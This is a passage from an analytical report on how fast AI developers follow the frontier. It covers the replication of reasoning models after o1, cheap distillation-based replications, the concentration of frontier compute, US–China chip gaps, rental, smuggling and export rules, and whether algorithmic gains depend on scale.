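Rivals had much less to work with in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Two charts showed o1's AIME score rising steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI also published test results and a few complete chains of thought. On AIME, the earlier GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent, o1-preview scored 44.6 percent, and o1, which was not yet available, scored 74.4 percent.

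OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training questions, the starting model or the amount of compute. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users only a summary. It gave several reasons, including user experience, the option of monitoring the model's unedited reasoning, and "competitive advantage". The concern about competitors was real, because a limited amount of training on such chains can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out.

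The o1 announcement did not give enough detail to rule out wrong guesses about the method. Some groups tried to reproduce o1 with tree search, in which a program explores many branching solutions, and others had several models work on a problem together. DeepSeek's method was simpler than either of these.

| Release | Model | Developer | Weeks after o1-preview | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
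| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 0 | No |
| November 20, 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 10 | No |
| November 28, 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 11 | Yes |
| December 19, 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 14 | No |
| January 20, 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 19 | Yes |
| January 20, 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 19 | No |
| February 17, 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 23 | No |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 | No |

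The earliest models to follow o1-preview matched it on only some benchmarks. Alibaba's QwQ scored 50 percent on AIME, above o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, QwQ scored 54.5 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for o1-preview.

R1 came much closer to the finished o1. It scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for the December 2024 version of o1. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. The largest difference was on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where R1 scored 30.1 percent and o1 scored 47 percent. o1 was ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both scores. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1 a true replication the day after its release.

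DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's best available model, but by then OpenAI had already announced a better one, o3, which it released in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, a chart that OpenAI showed at the release implies that the final version of o3 had ten times as much reasoning training as o1.

### What the method was worth in compute

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training by calculating how many times as much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models as a function of their pre-training compute, read off the compute corresponding to o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's actual compute. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about nine. Estimates for other tests and models, including Anthropic's, ranged from one to 100, with a central value of about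 ten.

The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. One guess is that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added. The gain varies by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no improvement. Mathematics and programming benefit most, probably because a program can check the answers.

Some of the gain also comes from using more compute when the model answers. With extended reasoning turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to these longer answers and half to the training. A developer with few chips can learn the method as well as anyone but needs the extra compute for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

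In the first example of the lag formula, a tenfold advantage in effective compute corresponds to a lead of 11 months. On suitable tasks, reasoning training could therefore have put OpenAI most of a year further ahead while no other developer had it. OpenAI lost that extra lead once DeepSeek had reasoning training too, but kept any lead that came from having more chips.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10^24 operations to train in total, and gives a speculative figure of 4×10^25 for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the later training stages added little. Pre-training accounts for nearly all of both totals. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations. If the tenfold difference is real, it mainly reflects how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3 rather than its reasoning method.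 V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o.

The reasoning stage used little compute compared with training V3. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero took 6×10^23 operations and cost about $1 million, but it had to guess how many answers the model wrote per step. DeepSeek later reported 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, which suggests that the estimate of operations was too high. At the speed Epoch AI assumed for an H800, the chips could have done at most 5.5×10^23 operations in that time. If they ran as efficiently as during V3's pre-training, they did about 1.3×10^23, or 4 percent of V3's total.

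This low cost helps explain how several developers could follow so quickly. A company that already had a good base model needed few extra chips to add reasoning. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI calculated that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match that of the largest training runs within about a year. The method was therefore cheap to copy only while it was new, and matching later versions would take far more compute.

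### How long the secret lasted

One interpretation of these events is that developers cannot keep ideas secret. OpenAI disclosed little, but its product showed that the approach worked. At least six other developers had reasoning models within six months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others know that the effort is worthwhile. It also reports a rumor that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

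The other reading is that secrecy worked well until OpenAI gave it up. The evidence is hearsay from an unnamed source, reported by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In this account, OpenAI had the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing the model. Its employees believed that other leading companies had found something similar, but those companies were well behind, so the release helped rivals more than OpenAI had expected. Greenblatt was surprised that the secret had held, given how much the press had written about the project.

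Greenblatt suggested that the few details published with the release helped rivals learn more than they had already heard as rumor, but that much of the information came from using the model. Rivals had also put little effort into copying the work while they were unsure how good the results were.

Both readings can be right, because they measure from different dates. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, but nobody outside the company knows when the method first worked well. If it was at the end of 2023, DeepSeek would have matched o1 almost 13 months after the discovery but only four months after the release of o1-preview. More than eight of those 13 months would have passed before OpenAI made the model public.

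The two rumors are also consistent with each other. If Anthropic really needed only two weeks, it probably already had most of the necessary skills and tools but had lacked a reason to prioritize the project. Its first reasoning model came out 22 weeks after that, so release dates can greatly overstate how long a rival took to learn a method.

DeepSeek's case supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek had published GRPO and used it on mathematics seven months before o1-preview, and Epoch AI found that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024. o1 added evidence that much more training of this kind, with much longer answers, would be worth the money. But DeepSeek may already have been working on long chains of thought, and might have released R1 at about the same time without o1. Its first preview came only ten weeks after OpenAI's, which is very little time to develop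 one from scratch.

OpenAI had shown that reasoning training worked, and DeepSeek explained how to do it when it released R1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that nearly all reinforcement learning research on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### Small replications

Universities and volunteers also reported reproducing o1 or R1, some for very little money. Most had trained their models on an existing reasoning model's answers and had not reproduced the training behind that model.

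A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried both approaches. In its first paper on replicating o1, the group used tree search to build long solutions that included mistakes and corrections, then trained a model on them. In the second, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), it collected tens of thousands of answers from o1 and trained a 72-billion-parameter model to imitate them. This was less work, and the model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for OpenAI's o1-mini. A difference of one problem could easily be luck, but the model had clearly come close to o1-preview without any new training method.

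Huang and colleagues published the result partly as a warning. They wrote that many groups were copying o1's answers without admitting it, which made claims of replication hard to assess. They also feared that researchers who relied on copying would stop developing new techniques.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples in *s1*. They collected 59,000 questions with answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose chains of thought were visible, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, and reached 56.7 percent when they also made the model continue working by adding "Wait" whenever it would otherwise have stopped.

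Only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 training answers were correct, and training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better. The model can't have learned much mathematics from so few examples, many of them wrong. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) returns to this experiment and concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights.

Hugging Face set out to rebuild everything DeepSeek had left out of its R1 release, mainly the training code and data. *Open R1* (2025) lists three steps: training smaller models on R1's answers, reproducing the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and repeating the whole process from a base model. The project announced in May 2025, four months after R1's release, that it had completed the first step with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 350,000 of R1's solutions. The model scored 52.7 percent on AIME, slightly better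 than DeepSeek's own model of the same size, which was made the same way. The project's page does not list the other two steps as complete.

TinyZero reproduced the training method on a very small scale. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* describes how Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter model. The only task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to search for solutions and check them, as R1-Zero had. Success at one number game is weak evidence of how the method performs on harder and more varied problems.

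The table also includes two models that Muennighoff and colleagues used for comparison.

| Project | Parameters | What the model learned from | Reported cost of training | Result | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 Replication Journey, second paper | 72 billion | Tens of thousands of o1's answers | – | 43% on AIME | Outputs |
| Sky-T1 | 32 billion | 17,000 of QwQ's answers | – | 43.3% on AIME | Outputs |
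| Bespoke-32B | 32 billion | 17,000 of R1's answers | – | 63.3% on AIME | Outputs |
| s1 | 32 billion | 1,000 of Gemini's answers | 7 chip-hours | 56.7% on AIME | Outputs |
| Open R1 | 7 billion | 350,000 of R1's answers | – | 52.7% on AIME | Outputs |
| TinyZero | 3 billion | Its own attempts at Countdown | $30 | Searches and checks in the game | Training method, on one task |

The low costs exclude pre-training, which was the most expensive part. Alibaba had trained the 32-billion-parameter model behind s1 on about 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5×10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The seven chip-hours of training for s1 added less than 0.001% to that. University researchers could make a reasoning model almost for free because Alibaba had already paid for the pre-training and given away the weights.

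Larger companies often combined copying with reinforcement learning. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's answers, then used 140,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning. Microsoft did the same on a far smaller scale with Phi-4-reasoning, using answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a developer could have produced its model without using another developer's model.

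Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 itself on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers those models had written. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out copying completely but thought it was probably unnecessary, because other laboratories' replication attempts suggested that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance.

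## 2022 to 2026: who gained access to frontier compute

Nearly everyone could get more compute in 2026 than in 2022, though a few American companies bought most of the new chips. Universities could build on Alibaba's free models with relatively few chips, but a developer that does its own pre-training needs far more. Some of the largest developers own almost no chips and rent them instead, so the total stock of chips, the share each company owns, and the amount each developer can use are separate measures.

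### A larger stock, mostly owned by five companies

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because data centers need months to install new chips.

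Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 percent of the stock of AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI calculated these shares from estimated purchases of chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and its data do not cover every owner.

The stock grew 3.3-fold a year, or about eightfold between those two dates. The five companies' holdings therefore grew about ninefold and everyone else's about sixfold. A company outside the top five could own several times as many chips as before but a smaller share of the total.

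### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories get only some of them. Both companies also use chips to choose which content and advertisements people see, and Google rents many to customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, based on their electrical capacity, financial filings and analysts' reports.

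| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rental |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rental |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, some rental |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centers |

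The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 31 percent of all chips sold by then. These figures include chips that serve users. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research in 2025, so it had far less than 1.7 million H100-equivalents for developing models.

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. At Emberson's growth rate, the world's stock of compute grew about 11-fold over the same period. OpenAI's electrical capacity rose less than tenfold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

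A new American company with enough money can reach this group quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by September 2024 its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis was the largest in the world, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which had since tripled in size, and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was already built, and it alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

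Anthropic could afford this because its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. Smaller developers have to compete with it for the same chips. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for model outputs is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

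Rental may therefore concentrate compute further. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute, quadruple it every year while the total triples, and would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production.

### The gap between the United States and China

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. In a December 2026 study for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Pilz and Khan project a ratio of about 10 to 1 between the top five American developers and the top five Chinese ones, with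 an interval from 6 to 18.

These ratios measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. The 7 to 1 ratio counts every chip in each country, including those in banks, universities and advertising systems. Pilz and Khan count only what the leading developers have, which is more relevant to training a frontier model. Their figure is also a projection, so it may include some widening of the gap after the period covered by the other two ratios.

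Counting chips by location leaves those that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's total. If ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia from a foreign cloud company, they count as Malaysian even though a Chinese company uses them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The higher figure is an upper bound, not a likely amount, and cloud providers do not publish the actual number.

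If the shares of 72 and 10 percent applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States would have 14.4 million and China 2 million. If Chinese companies rented another 670,000 in third countries, which is the lower figure, the US-to-China ratio would fall from about 7 to 1 to a little over 5 to 1.

The choice of unit matters too. H100-equivalents reflect only a chip's peak speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures in 8-bit operations per second. But when a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the speed of these reads, then matters more than peak speed.

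Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, is an extreme case. It does only about 15 percent as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, but its memory is about 20 percent faster. Before the United States restricted H20s in April 2025, China had imported enough of them to equal about 220,000 H100s. By memory bandwidth, those chips would be equivalent to about 1.75 million H100s. Recounting only the H20s this way lowers the ratio from about 7:1 to 4:1.

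That calculation is rough, because the bandwidth of every other chip should change too, but it shows that China is probably less far behind in running models than in training them. The choice of measure also affects the estimated growth rate. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

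The interval of 6 to 18 produces a proportionally narrower range of lags. With the growth rates in the first row of the lag formula, a sixfold shortage of compute puts a follower about nine months behind, and an 18-fold shortage about 14 months.

### Renting abroad

Chinese developers can rent the newest American chips soon after they go on sale. The table lists some recent deals, all made public through press reports or company filings. *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (AI钦天监, 2026) describes the first two. *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on the third, and *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) covers the fourth.

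| Chinese user | Provider | Location | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle | Southeast Asia | About 100,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s |
| ByteDance | Nscale | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s |

Tencent's lease with Oracle is worth about $7 billion over five years, or about $1.60 per chip-hour. If all the chips in the table are from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, each has the computing power of at least 2.3 H100s. Together they would equal about 330,000 H100s, a fifth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

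Smaller Chinese developers also rent compute. Moonshot obtained Blackwell chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and Zhipu AI signed revenue-sharing agreements with foreign cloud companies. After Zhipu released its GLM-5 model, demand rose so fast that the company temporarily ran out of compute.

### Smuggling and resale

Chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total and slightly more than xAI had at the time.

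Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of chip smuggling. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and news investigations, went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Most of these are in two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI reduced the total to account for claims that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived. It then assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public and scaled the total up to about 530,000.

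The other estimate starts from sales inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. Journalists found about 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and one described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. Multiplying the number of sellers by a plausible volume for each gives about 700,000 chips.

The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling. The share of smuggling that becomes public could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Trade records do show a large discrepancy, though. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

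Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. A developer that paid double for all its chips would get half as much compute for its money, which would add 3.3 months to the lag in the formula's first example. Even so, smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

### Chips made in China

The research firm Bernstein, cited by AI钦天监, forecasts that Huawei will supply more than half of the AI chips sold in China in 2026 and Nvidia only about 8 percent. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The Hudson Institute cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, measured in equivalents of the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, of 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States.

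Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 1 reached that size in September 2024, about two years before Epoch AI published its estimate for Horinger in November 2026. The delay may be shorter, since Horinger may have reached that size some months before the estimate was published, and China may have larger data centers that outsiders have not measured. Even so, published methods such as GRPO and Muon took only four to seven months to reach another developer.

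Better software can make Chinese chips more useful. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released free programs for training and running large models on Huawei's Ascend chips, matching those it had published for Nvidia's. Other developers can use these programs immediately, but they still have to wait for Huawei to make the chips.

### What limits the supply

Factory capacity is the main limit on Chinese chip production. Huawei's American competitors can increase production much faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its quarterly shipments to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In those three months, it shipped about as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

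Electricity is less of a problem for China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that China's data centers have a capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. Published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, and these totals include data centers not used for AI. But the capacity ratio of 2.3 to 1 is far below any of the compute ratios, so China is much more likely to be short of chips than of data center capacity.

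Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year, an average of over $160 billion each. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they cannot easily pay for more chips out of revenue.

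The leaders also have financial limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend their savings to keep growing at the same rate.

### Export rules

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It required licenses for H20 exports in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip. The United States has also licensed some exports of the H200, a faster version of the H100.

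The H200 remains useful even though newer chips exist. The Institute for Progress estimated that H200s are about as good as Blackwell chips for many tasks that involve running a model, and that Blackwell clusters have a 1.5-fold advantage in training. A Chinese laboratory with enough H200s could therefore match an American training cluster at about 50 percent higher cost.

Until November 2026, the rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not buy. In May of that year, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained that the Commerce Department could have restricted remote use by attaching conditions to export licenses, but had not historically done so. The department had even less power over chips inside the United States, because selling computing power to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Carnegie suggested that the government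 might have left rental unrestricted on purpose, to observe what Chinese companies were doing and keep them dependent on American suppliers.

The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires suppliers to get licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* adds that the rule also requires licenses for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Four days after the rule took effect, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted companies.

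It is too early to see the effect on Chinese developers. Rhodium Group instead compares two possible policies. In the first, the United States lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States strictly enforces the limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200s. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms could use.

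| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, Chinese production could affect the compute gap as much as American policy does. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production would leave the same fivefold gap as looser rules with slow growth. A wider gap would also affect the lag less than the ratios suggest. If the gap between leading developers rose from sevenfold to 12-fold, the follower in the formula's first example would fall less than three months further behind.

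### When will $1 million buy GPT-3's compute?

A developer that can't raise its budget can still wait for chips to become cheaper. By Cottier's estimate, OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run, which ended in October 2019. Suppose another developer has a fixed sum B, the run originally cost C, and the amount of compute a dollar buys rises by a fraction r each year. If nothing else changes, the wait in years is

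t = ln(C / B) / ln(1 + r)

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically improved by about 30 percent a year. The higher estimate of 49 percent gives a more optimistic answer.

| Fixed sum | Wait at 30 percent a year | Wait at 49 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| $1 million | 9.5 years | 6.2 years |
| $100,000 | 18.2 years | 12.0 years |

At these two rates, $1 million would first buy enough compute to train GPT-3 in early 2026 or in 2029. Both dates are probably too late, because Meta trained its copy of GPT-3 for an estimated $1.7 million by January 2022, several years before either rate would allow. Chip prices and peak speeds don't capture what Meta gained from larger memory and better software. Prices can also rise, as they did for renters in 2026.

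Better methods would have reduced the cost faster. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, they would cut it to a twelfth in about 2.3 years on the same hardware.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster than chip prices fell. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 1,600 times as many operations to train as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced five years earlier. Over those five years, the compute that a fixed budget could buy grew only four to eight times, so the ratio between the largest training run and what a developer with that budget could afford grew 200 to 400 times.

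## 2025 and 2026: tests of whether better algorithms help without more compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result roughly every eight months. This is the source of the common assumption that the requirement falls to about a third each year. If everyone gained at that rate, a developer with a fixed set of chips could do after five years what had once taken 180 times as many. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that small developers gained far less.

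Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores for predicting the next word in standard collections of text. They took a formula of the same form as DeepMind's Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D with "effective" quantities that also grow with the year of publication Y:

N_eff = N · e^(p(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(q(Y − Y₀))

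Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are the rates of improvement that best fit the data. If newer models predict text as well as older ones with twice the parameters, the fit attributes the factor of two to better methods. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q.

They tried about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling the versions gave 7.5 months, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 to 22.5. That interval is very wide, since halving every two months is a 64-fold gain each year and every 22 months is a 1.5-fold gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of two- to sixfold a year.

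Extended over nine years, the central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that some recent methods might do little for small models.

### Small gains on a small budget

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed up on that warning in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in 2025 and since revised. In ablation experiments, they removed one improvement from a model, retrained it and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements they tested, such as newer optimizers and ways of encoding word order, saved less than half the compute.

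The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, which were better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times less than 22,000.

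They found a likely explanation when they trained Transformers and LSTMs, which read a passage one word at a time, at several sizes. According to the revised figures, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 29 times less at 3×10^16. The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.

The gain grows because the two designs have scaling curves with different slopes. Leaving aside the error that no model can remove, each design's error falls as a power of compute C:

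L_old = A · C^(−α) and L_new = B · C^(−β)

Solving for the compute that the old design would need to match the new one, and dividing by C, gives

gain = (A/B)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

The gain is the same for everyone if the slopes α and β are equal, and it rises with C if β is larger. In the first version's results, 30 times more compute raised the gain about fourfold, so ten times more compute would raise it about 2.6-fold.

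Suppose a leader and a follower with a tenth of its compute both adopt the Transformer on the day the paper appears. Measured by the compute an LSTM would have needed to match them, the gap between them grows from tenfold to 26-fold, even though both use the same algorithm. The follower's lag in months need not grow, because the Transformer also makes the leader's effective compute rise faster. But a developer whose compute stays fixed misses most of the later gains.

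The gain from switching to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and training text also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold when extrapolating to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

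Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to compare a developer whose compute grew with the frontier between 2017 and 2025 with one whose compute stayed at 10^18 operations. The first developer's efficiency doubled every seven months, and the second's every 13 months. Nearly all of the second developer's gain came from switching to the Transformer.

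The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but that its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. Followers adopted the Transformer years ago, so they can get more out of it only by adding compute.

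The weak point is the extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations and the paper's first version drew conclusions about models at 10^23. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, objects in the Epoch AI essay on software progress that the dependence on scale might itself change over so wide a range. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than theirs did. When they raised or lowered the difference between the slopes by 25 percent, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that large developers gained more from the Transformer than small ones, but the 352-fold figure could be far off.

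### Methods that work at any size

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent methods, which bring similar gains at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little, or even do harm, until a model is large. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer was worth a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts 7 to 11, and they class both as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalization and rotary position encoding, were each worth a factor of about 1.7.

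They then tested several methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each model for 50,000 steps. The table shows each method's compute-equivalent gain over a version without it, so a figure below one means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
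| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganizes the Transformer's calculations so that they run faster, without reducing the number of operations. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a model is in use, and sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones.

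The compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues had expected. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half when model size roughly doubled. The two sizes are too close together to show whether that decline would continue. The last two figures in the right-hand column are also doubtful, because both methods ended with a lower error than the baseline, which by the paper's formula should give a gain of at least one.

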